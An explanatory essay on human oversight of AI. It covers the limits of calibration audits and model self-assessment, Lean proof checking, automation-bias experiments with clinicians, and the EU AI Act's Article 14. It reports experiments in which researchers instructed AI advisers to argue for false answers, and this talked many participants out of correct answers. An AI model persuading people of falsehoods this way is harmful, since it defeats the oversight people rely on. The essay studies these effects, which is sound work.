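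Some of the paper's more alarming numbers are worst cases. Wang calculates that auditing a system that passes its output through ten steps, each with *L* = 2, could take 1,024 times as many cases as auditing one step. This assumes that every step magnifies the gap as much as it can. In a real system with two steps, *L* was 3.05, compared with 1.41 for a single model. Wang also calculates that measuring calibration for a group making up 5% of patients takes 20 times as many cases as measuring it for the whole population. That holds for random sampling, but a hospital that can pick out those patients' records can avoid most of the extra work.

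### A model's judgement of itself

Wang proves that, in the worst case, asking a model about its own reliability cannot establish how reliable it is, although asking would take much less work than checking its answers. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of 1,000 answers. Its calibration error is zero if 95% of them are right and 0.30 if 65% are. The questions, the answers and everything the model writes about its own reliability could be identical in both cases. Any method that uses only this material must give the same estimate for both, so it will be off by at least 0.15 in one of them. Asking the model a million more times would not help, because telling the two cases apart requires knowing the correct answers.

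The argument also applies to a second model that evaluates the first without access to the right answers. In practice, though, a second model with extensive medical knowledge will often produce the right answer itself, so its evaluations still provide some evidence of the first model's accuracy. To find out how much, someone has to compare those evaluations with real outcomes, and repeat the comparison for each new kind of patient.

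Self-assessment can also be useful. In Wang's tests on MMLU, three models were more often right when they were more confident, so their confidence could help a hospital decide which answers to check first. Their confidence did not reliably predict the size of the calibration gap. This finding is consistent with the proof, but it is weak evidence because it rests on correlations across a small number of confidence bins.

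An auditor with white-box access to a model still needs the right answers to check its calibration, because calibration depends on the patients as well as the model. White-box access may help the auditor find other kinds of faults, but cryptographic theory allows for hidden faults that no efficient test can find.

### When checking is easier than producing

For some tasks, an overseer can check the result completely without knowing anything about who produced it. It is very hard to find the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed primes and see whether the answer matches.

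Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check. The author has to spell out every step, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A reader who trusts the kernel and understands the statement of the theorem doesn't need to trust the author, or even follow the proof.

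In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by its model Claude. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long, far more than any mathematician could read. But the theorem's statement takes one line, and a second program confirmed that it matched the version already in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

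The theorem's earlier history shows how hard it is to check a proof by reading it. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in three days of lectures in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, partly with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. An expert's reputation could give other mathematicians a reason to study a proof like this, but it could not establish whether every step was right.

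The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and Lean's editor still shows check marks beside a finished theorem that depends on an earlier result with such a gap. A reader should therefore also have Lean list every assumption that the theorem uses.

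For the strictest check, the reader writes the statement herself or examines someone else's. A program called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof has the same statement and definitions, and runs the proof through several independently written kernels. She still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the kernels, and that the statement means what she thinks it means.

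A check also covers only the theorem submitted. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. OpenAI also argues in its papers that infinitely many exist, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

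The papers also reach the main result by a second route, using methods that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop. Nobody had yet checked that route in Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that the route might therefore be nonsense and invited readers to help write the missing Lean proof. OpenAI has not named the model behind the papers, but that does not affect the theorem already checked in Lean.

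### From mathematics to software

Engineers can also prove that a program has a certain property, though until recently this took years of expert work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

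Developers had previously tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Like other kinds of sampling, fuzzing can't check every case. There are about 10^241 possible inputs of just 100 bytes, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover them all, and Claude's proofs apply to every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

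The proofs still cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They show only that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so a library could pass even if it always returned the wrong answer.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but people without that interest agree. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) points out that people must decide on a property before they can verify it. He has long taught and advocated TLA+, a language for describing and checking software designs.

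The main obstacle to proving that an AI model behaves safely is that its safety depends partly on the world outside the machine, which is hard to describe exactly. Engineers know how to describe a machine's states exactly, so they can specify what it means for a program never to read memory outside its allotted area. Whether a model warns of sepsis in time also depends on patients. To prove that it does, someone would have to define "sepsis" and "in time" precisely, and then describe mathematically how patients fall ill and how their readings change. The proof would apply to real patients only if that description were right, and checking this would require data, with all the limits of sampling.

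Safety is harder still to prove for language models. A developer might want to prove that a model never helps anyone build a weapon. But whether a paragraph of chemistry counts as help depends on who is reading it and what they already know, and nobody has a formal definition that covers every possible text. The developer could instead prove that the model never outputs any of a thousand forbidden phrases, but a user could still get the same information in other words.

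Narrower theorems can still be useful. A hospital could ask for proof that a higher temperature never lowers a patient's sepsis score, if that is how its doctors think the score should work. Proving this would be easy for a one-page formula but might be very difficult for a large network. The hospital could also ask for proof that the software around the model never sends patient records outside the hospital, whatever the model outputs. Engineers could prove this without understanding the model, as long as they had correctly listed every way that data can leave the hospital.

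## Experiments on people who check AI advice

Nobody can prove most AI advice correct the way Lean checks a theorem, so organisations usually ask a person to review it. To test how well this works, researchers give people a series of cases with advice from a real or simulated AI system, make some of the advice wrong on purpose, and count how often people follow the right advice and the wrong advice. A perfect checker would follow all of the right advice and none of the wrong, while someone who accepts everything would follow all of both.

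Following wrong advice is an error of commission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes this from an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them, such as a nurse who gets no sepsis alert and does not look closely at the patient. Experiments with language models mostly measure errors of commission, because they give participants advice on every case.

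The method comes from research on pilots and plant operators. In the 1990s Muir and Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with an unreliable automatic pump, and found that they used the pump less as they lost trust in it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which an automated aid sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. Students with the aid missed many events that students without it caught by reading the same gauges. In a later experiment, students made fewer such errors if they had to answer for their overall accuracy.

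Experiments on doctors use the same design. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
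|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right, but it more than doubled their accuracy when the suggestions were wrong. Even so, the most experienced group misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. A real product would probably make fewer errors than the one in the experiment, and radiologists who rarely saw errors might be less alert to them.

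### Doctors given flawed advice

A language model can give a doctor reasons as well as a rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

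The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. For each case, physicians earned up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis, one point for each plausible alternative and each correct piece of evidence for or against it, and up to three points for proposing next steps. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

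Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 percentage points, but the study's main estimate is 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), adjusted using a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups. With 22 physicians in each group, one group could easily have stronger doctors by chance. The adjusted gap would be larger than the raw one if the doctors who got flawed advice were slightly stronger to begin with.

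Only three of that group's six cases contained errors. If the averages cover all six and the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on a flawed case was about 28 points. It was probably larger for physicians who read the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might have done as much damage. The comparison group shows that the errors caused worse diagnoses, but nobody in the trial got advice from a person, so the trial cannot show whether doctors defer to a machine more than they would to a colleague or a textbook. It also does not show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because the error-free recommendations may have raised the comparison group's scores and so explain part of the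 gap.

Experiments that also test clinicians without AI can measure the harm more directly. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from 223 healthcare professionals, whose accuracy fell below their unaided level when the AI was wrong. Bad AI advice can therefore be worse than none, although these studies did not include human advisers either.

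Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

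That is a useful gain, but the interval is wide, and the design cannot separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the lights. The lights also showed physicians which cases three other models doubted, so the physicians were partly relying on more AI advice. As with Goldman's second endorsement, this helps only if the other models do not share the first one's mistakes. A hospital that adopted the lights would need to know how often they turned green for a wrong answer.

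### Whether people learn from a bad adviser

Someone who uses the same system every day might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. They got about half the questions right.

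The participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, both kinds of adviser argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

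The first experiment used 123 psychology undergraduates at one American university, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the adviser. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. In both, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had most confidently got right, so the adviser had the harder task of talking the student out of a correct answer. This experiment also randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, which makes its comparison of the two conditions more reliable.

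| Fifth question | Adviser's record so far | Students who followed the adviser, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure (experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student was unsure (experiments 1 and 2) | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student was confidently right (experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student was confidently right (experiment 3) | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

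Students clearly distinguished the good adviser from the bad one only when they received feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show that unhelpful advisers were more persuasive.

A good record could also do harm. In the third experiment, the adviser's last piece of advice was always wrong. Students had been 95% confident, on average, in their correct answers, but two-thirds of those who had seen the helpful adviser proved right four times gave up the correct answer. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Here the record did reflect how the adviser had behaved, but students couldn't tell from it that the behaviour was about to change. A model that an update has made worse could mislead its users in the same way.

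The adviser's arguments mattered as well as its record. In the third experiment, students who saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct switched 17% of the time, compared with 42% for students who had a conversation. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its final advice. They could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

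People were somewhat able to detect false arguments, but mainly on questions where they were already confident. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true claims had almost no advantage over false ones when a participant was 50% confident, and an advantage of about 17 percentage points at 90%. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they answered with at least 90% confidence. Those who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the adviser, although people who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better.

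The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online instead of students. Some of these adults were the advisers and argued for answers the researchers assigned. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. When the adviser argued for a false answer in the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the humans 33%.

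This partly answers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since the same false claims misled more people when they came from an AI. However, the human advisers had no particular knowledge of the questions, and their messages had a median length of 56 characters, compared with 237 for GPT-5. A senior doctor might be as persuasive as the model. The researchers also did not tell people whether their adviser was human. About half of those with a human adviser guessed that it was an AI, but that guess made little difference to whether they followed the advice. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come more from its arguments than from greater trust in machines, though experiments that change only the adviser's label test this better.

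These experiments probably overstate how persuasive a model is when it makes an ordinary mistake, because the researchers told the advisers to persuade people, with false statements if necessary. Participants also had no financial reason to be right. The finding about feedback is more likely to carry over, although the researchers tested people without feedback only among students. Real feedback is often less clear than a correct answer on a screen, as when a patient gets antibiotics after a sepsis alert and stays well. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, even though the treatment in one experiment had no effect.

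### Whether explanations help

In two experiments, explanations did little to help people tell good AI advice from bad. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy with the biased model from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians working alone were much more accurate, at 73.0%.

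Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose, but recent results are similar to earlier ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice from AI that combines several types of data. People followed 69.9% of correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no detectable change.

Explanations like these can raise people's accuracy without helping them catch more of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. At the rates in that experiment, people would get about 639 cases right without explanations and 672 with them, but they would still fail to correct about 120 of the AI's 200 errors. The gain comes from accepting more of the AI's correct advice, which matters less to an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

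Explanations that point to evidence may be safer than ones that only summarise a conclusion. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested an AI fact-checker whose explanations picked out the relevant parts of its sources. People who saw these explanations followed wrong advice no more often than people who saw none. Earlier studies had found that more general summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people found the explanations helpful even though the explanations did not measurably change how much they relied on the AI. So a hospital should not take its doctors' approval of an explanation feature as evidence that it helps them catch mistakes.

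The most favourable recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a single diagnosis.

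Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice and 30.6% of the plain advice. The step-by-step advice was also more accurate (80% compared with 75%), because asking the model to reason changed some of its answers. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that allowed for the model's accuracy, but not when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. The experiment had only four wrong diagnoses in one format and five in the other, too few to measure error-catching precisely.

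The list of five diagnoses did worst. When the model's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists shown the list gave the model's wrong diagnosis 80% of the time. There was reason to expect a list to help, because doctors often consider several possibilities to avoid fixing on one too early. The formats were wrong on different cases, which may account for part of the list's poor result. The result is still a good reason to test an explanation format on known errors before using it.

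### Advice that people wrongly reject

People can also trust AI too little. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion": people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. According to epocrates, algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert people.

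These findings can be reconciled, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, whereas the students in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues never learned whether their adviser was right. Seeing errors reduces people's trust, sometimes by too much, but their trust stays high when the errors are hidden. Experts may be more averse because they notice more errors, or because they overrate their own judgement.

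Trials have found that doctors sometimes fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to the summary in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. In *Better Together*, however, Mitchell (2025) reports a later trial in which physicians with a chatbot did better than those without one on several patient-care tasks, and spent longer on each case.

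In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. Adding the AI improved results when people alone outperformed it. When the AI alone did better, adding a person made results worse, according to Medical Economics.

The rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show how this can happen. Without explanations, people failed to follow about 30% of the correct advice and failed to correct 60% of the wrong advice, so they trusted the AI both too little and too much. If the AI were right in 800 of 1,000 cases, they would change about 241 correct answers to wrong ones and correct 80 wrong ones, leaving 639 correct answers instead of the 800 they would get by accepting everything. At those rates, checking improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. The rates would probably change with a better or worse AI, but a very accurate one leaves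 few errors to catch and many correct answers that people could wrongly change.

A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they introduce several harmless errors but stop one fatal prescription. The overseer can also limit these errors by asking reviewers to overrule the AI only when they have specific evidence against its answer.

It is also unclear how much of this happens outside experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. The paper treats this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. They may have used it critically or ignored it. Their notes also would not show whether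 a report had confirmed a mistake they were already making.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The company that develops such a system or puts it on the market must supply it in a form that lets human overseers "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on its output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system.

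These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, amended the Act and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

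The experiments suggest that knowing AI advice can be wrong will not be enough to protect people from its errors. The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Jones and colleagues warned every participant that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Neither experiment had an untrained or unwarned group for comparison, so the training and warnings may have done some good. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of automation research that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

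Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the bias occurs among the staff of the organisation using the system. The provider controls the screen design, but not the staff's workload or incentives. The Act separately requires the organisation to assign overseers with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, because to show that an overseer was biased, a regulator needs to know what the unbiased decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI.

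For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. The second person adds little protection if both see the same high-confidence match and neither has other evidence.

A regulator could use planted errors to test overseers against known answers, which ordinary cases lack. A hospital could take old cases with established diagnoses, put mistakes into some of the AI's recommendations, and measure how many mistakes its doctors catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. Telling the doctors which mistakes they missed would also give them some of the feedback that daily work often does not.

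## Experiments on credentials, expert labels and technical appearance

In most of the experiments on doctors and students, researchers varied the quality of the advice. Other experiments kept the content the same and changed how impressive it looked by adding an equation, an author's name or a label. They measured whether people rated the work more highly, became more willing to rely on it, or checked it less. These outcomes are easy to confuse. Less checking matters most to an overseer, because it let more faults through in the earlier calculation of a credential's worth.

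### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this by showing each of 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added a final sentence that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

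Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating with the equation minus rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is modest, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The equation had no detectable effect on the 16 people with medical degrees, but with so few people, the true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 12. General research experience gave no protection, as the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

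Training in the relevant subject may have helped, although people who choose to study mathematics or science could differ from the others in many ways. Eriksson points to a similar result from 2008, when Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found these explanations more satisfying, but neuroscientists did not.

The higher ratings may have a more charitable explanation. The extra sentence said that the researchers had built a model, and someone who has seen only an abstract might reasonably assume that the full paper explains it. Eriksson did not test a relevant equation, or an extra sentence without an equation, so we can't tell from his results whether raters were awed by the mathematics or were giving credit for apparent extra work.

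Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, suggests why obscurity might impress people. Readers normally consider it a fault, but they often judge an intellectual guru's writing profound because they have failed to grasp it. If they trust the author, they can assume that the text is difficult because the ideas are deep. Sperber argues that this can lead to runaway overappreciation across a population, presumably because each admirer gives others a reason to trust the guru. Eriksson's abstracts were not presented as the work of a guru, so this account fits his results only if readers defer to mathematics itself.

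### A Nobel laureate's name

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested the effect of an author's name on expert reviewers. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the copies they received named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. The main comparison uses 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not have affected who agreed to take part.

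| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

If an editor sent the paper to two such reviewers and they judged it independently, the chance that neither would recommend rejection would be about 60% with Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% with Inoua's. Reviewers also rated the conclusions as better supported by the same data when they saw Smith's name. Reviewers with more citations of their own were no less affected by the name.

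Using the author's name isn't necessarily irrational, because a laureate's earlier work is some evidence about his next paper. Nobody knows how good this paper was, so the experiment cannot show which group of reviewers judged it most accurately. But an editor usually knows the author's name already, and if the reviews reflect it too, the editor counts the same evidence twice.

This experiment used one paper and one pair of names, and the names may also have suggested different nationalities to reviewers. Prestige probably matters less in some other settings. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* found little sign that reviewers favour authors from high-status countries and universities. An author's Nobel prize is a much stronger signal than a university's name. A hospital comparing two sepsis models on its own records could still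 easily avoid this bias by hiding the vendors' names from the staff who judge the results.

### Sounding like an expert and being called one

Readers can also infer who wrote something from its style. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tried to separate the effect of style from the effect of a label. ChatGPT wrote advice in a neutral, analytical style for eight personal finance scenarios, such as paying off credit card debt. The researchers then rewrote each piece by hand in the measured style of a certified financial planner and in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each of 285 American adults rated four pieces of advice, with correct labels, no labels or wrong labels.

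Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Among those who saw no labels, the planner's style did better on eight questions, so the writing accounted for much of its advantage. Correct labels made little difference, but wrong ones could raise ratings of the AI style. Participants rated the overall quality of AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher with an expert label than with no label.

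A second paper by the same researchers, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), appears to analyse the same experiment, so it is not independent evidence. Across all three styles, an expert label raised ratings of overall quality by 0.25 standard deviations and willingness to follow the advice by 0.21, compared with no label. The estimated increase in trust was 0.18, which could be due to chance. The effects of style and label largely added together, so a system that sounds like a professional and carries an expert label would gain from both. Language models can easily imitate professional writing, whether or not a professional has reviewed the advice.

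All the advice in this experiment was meant to be sound, so the experiment cannot show whether an expert label makes people accept bad advice. Participants also said only what they would do, with no money at stake. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label may prompt scrutiny while an expert label encourages deference, because participants distinguished the three styles most clearly when the advice carried an AI label. This is weak evidence for the claim, and the second paper tested whether the effect of style depended on the label and found no evidence that it did.

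### Labels on bad arguments

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with help from AI, but the researchers gave different participants different accounts of who wrote them. At the end, participants also rated how much they trusted the commenter, and both ratings used five-point scales.

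| Label on the comments | Logic rating for comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Comments without a fallacy were rated about 3.8 on average, and the label made little difference to them. Participants who saw no label therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points above flawed ones, while a "human" label cut that gap to about 0.5. The label made people much worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, even though "human" is hardly a credential, since almost any author could claim it, and they had everything they needed to judge the logic. They were about as confident in their judgements under this label as under any other.

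The table also qualifies the common finding that people trust work less when they learn that AI produced it. Trust was lower with an AI label than with a human one, but about the same as with no label. The financial experiment also found no detectable difference between an AI label and no label. In both cases, the gap seems to arise because a human or expert label raises trust, not because an AI label lowers it. However, Nahar and colleagues cite other research in which people rated writing and news lower because AI was involved.

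The researchers gave the same comments and labels to three language models, whose ratings barely changed with the label. But the models rated sound comments only about 0.7, 0.7 and 1.2 points higher than flawed ones, a smaller gap than among people who saw no label. Replacing people with models might reduce the influence of a famous name, but removing the label would have helped more in this task. Newer models may do better.

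### Do people check less?

These experiments show fairly clearly that signs of status or expertise can raise ratings of identical work. They give some evidence about how much people rely on the work and very little about how much they check it.

| Experiment | Sign of quality | Higher rating | More willing to rely | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson | Irrelevant equation | Yes, mainly outside science | Not measured | Not measured |
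| Huber and colleagues | Laureate's name | Yes | Yes, if recommending publication counts | No difference in days taken |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Expert label | Yes | Yes, in stated intentions | Not measured |
| Nahar and colleagues | Human label | Yes, for flawed comments | More trust; no decision to observe | Possibly; 11% less time |

The most direct evidence of less checking is the time Nahar and colleagues recorded. Participants who thought a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance, took 25 minutes and 5 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for everyone else. If the whole difference came from reading the comments, it amounts to six seconds per comment. The researchers interpret the shorter time as a sign of shallower thinking. Participants could also have been faster because they agreed with the comments, since someone who finds a comment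 convincing has less to puzzle over. The times are close to the median for the entire survey, so they may include the other questions.

In the Nobel experiment, Huber and colleagues found no relevant difference in how long reviewers took to submit their reports. This is only weak evidence that reviewers checked the famous author's paper as carefully, since a reviewer can keep a paper for three weeks and spend an hour reading it. Fame also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody. The famous name therefore attracted more willing reviewers, although they were then more lenient. Similarly, a famous company's AI model may attract more testing than an obscure one, because outside researchers have more reason to test it.

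Overseers plausibly check prestigious models less, but these experiments have not established that they do. Researchers could test this better by planting an error in a model's documentation, varying only the developer's name, and recording which pages people open and which figures they recalculate.

### When people prefer simplicity

Technical complexity does not always impress people, especially when they have to use the system themselves. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) reviews research showing that users trust algorithms more when they can predict them. Many social media users, for example, want a feed that puts the newest posts first. This is hard to compare with Eriksson's result, because his participants were judging somebody else's research and did not have to use the equation. None of the experiments described here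 tested which of two equally accurate models people rely on when told that one is more complex.

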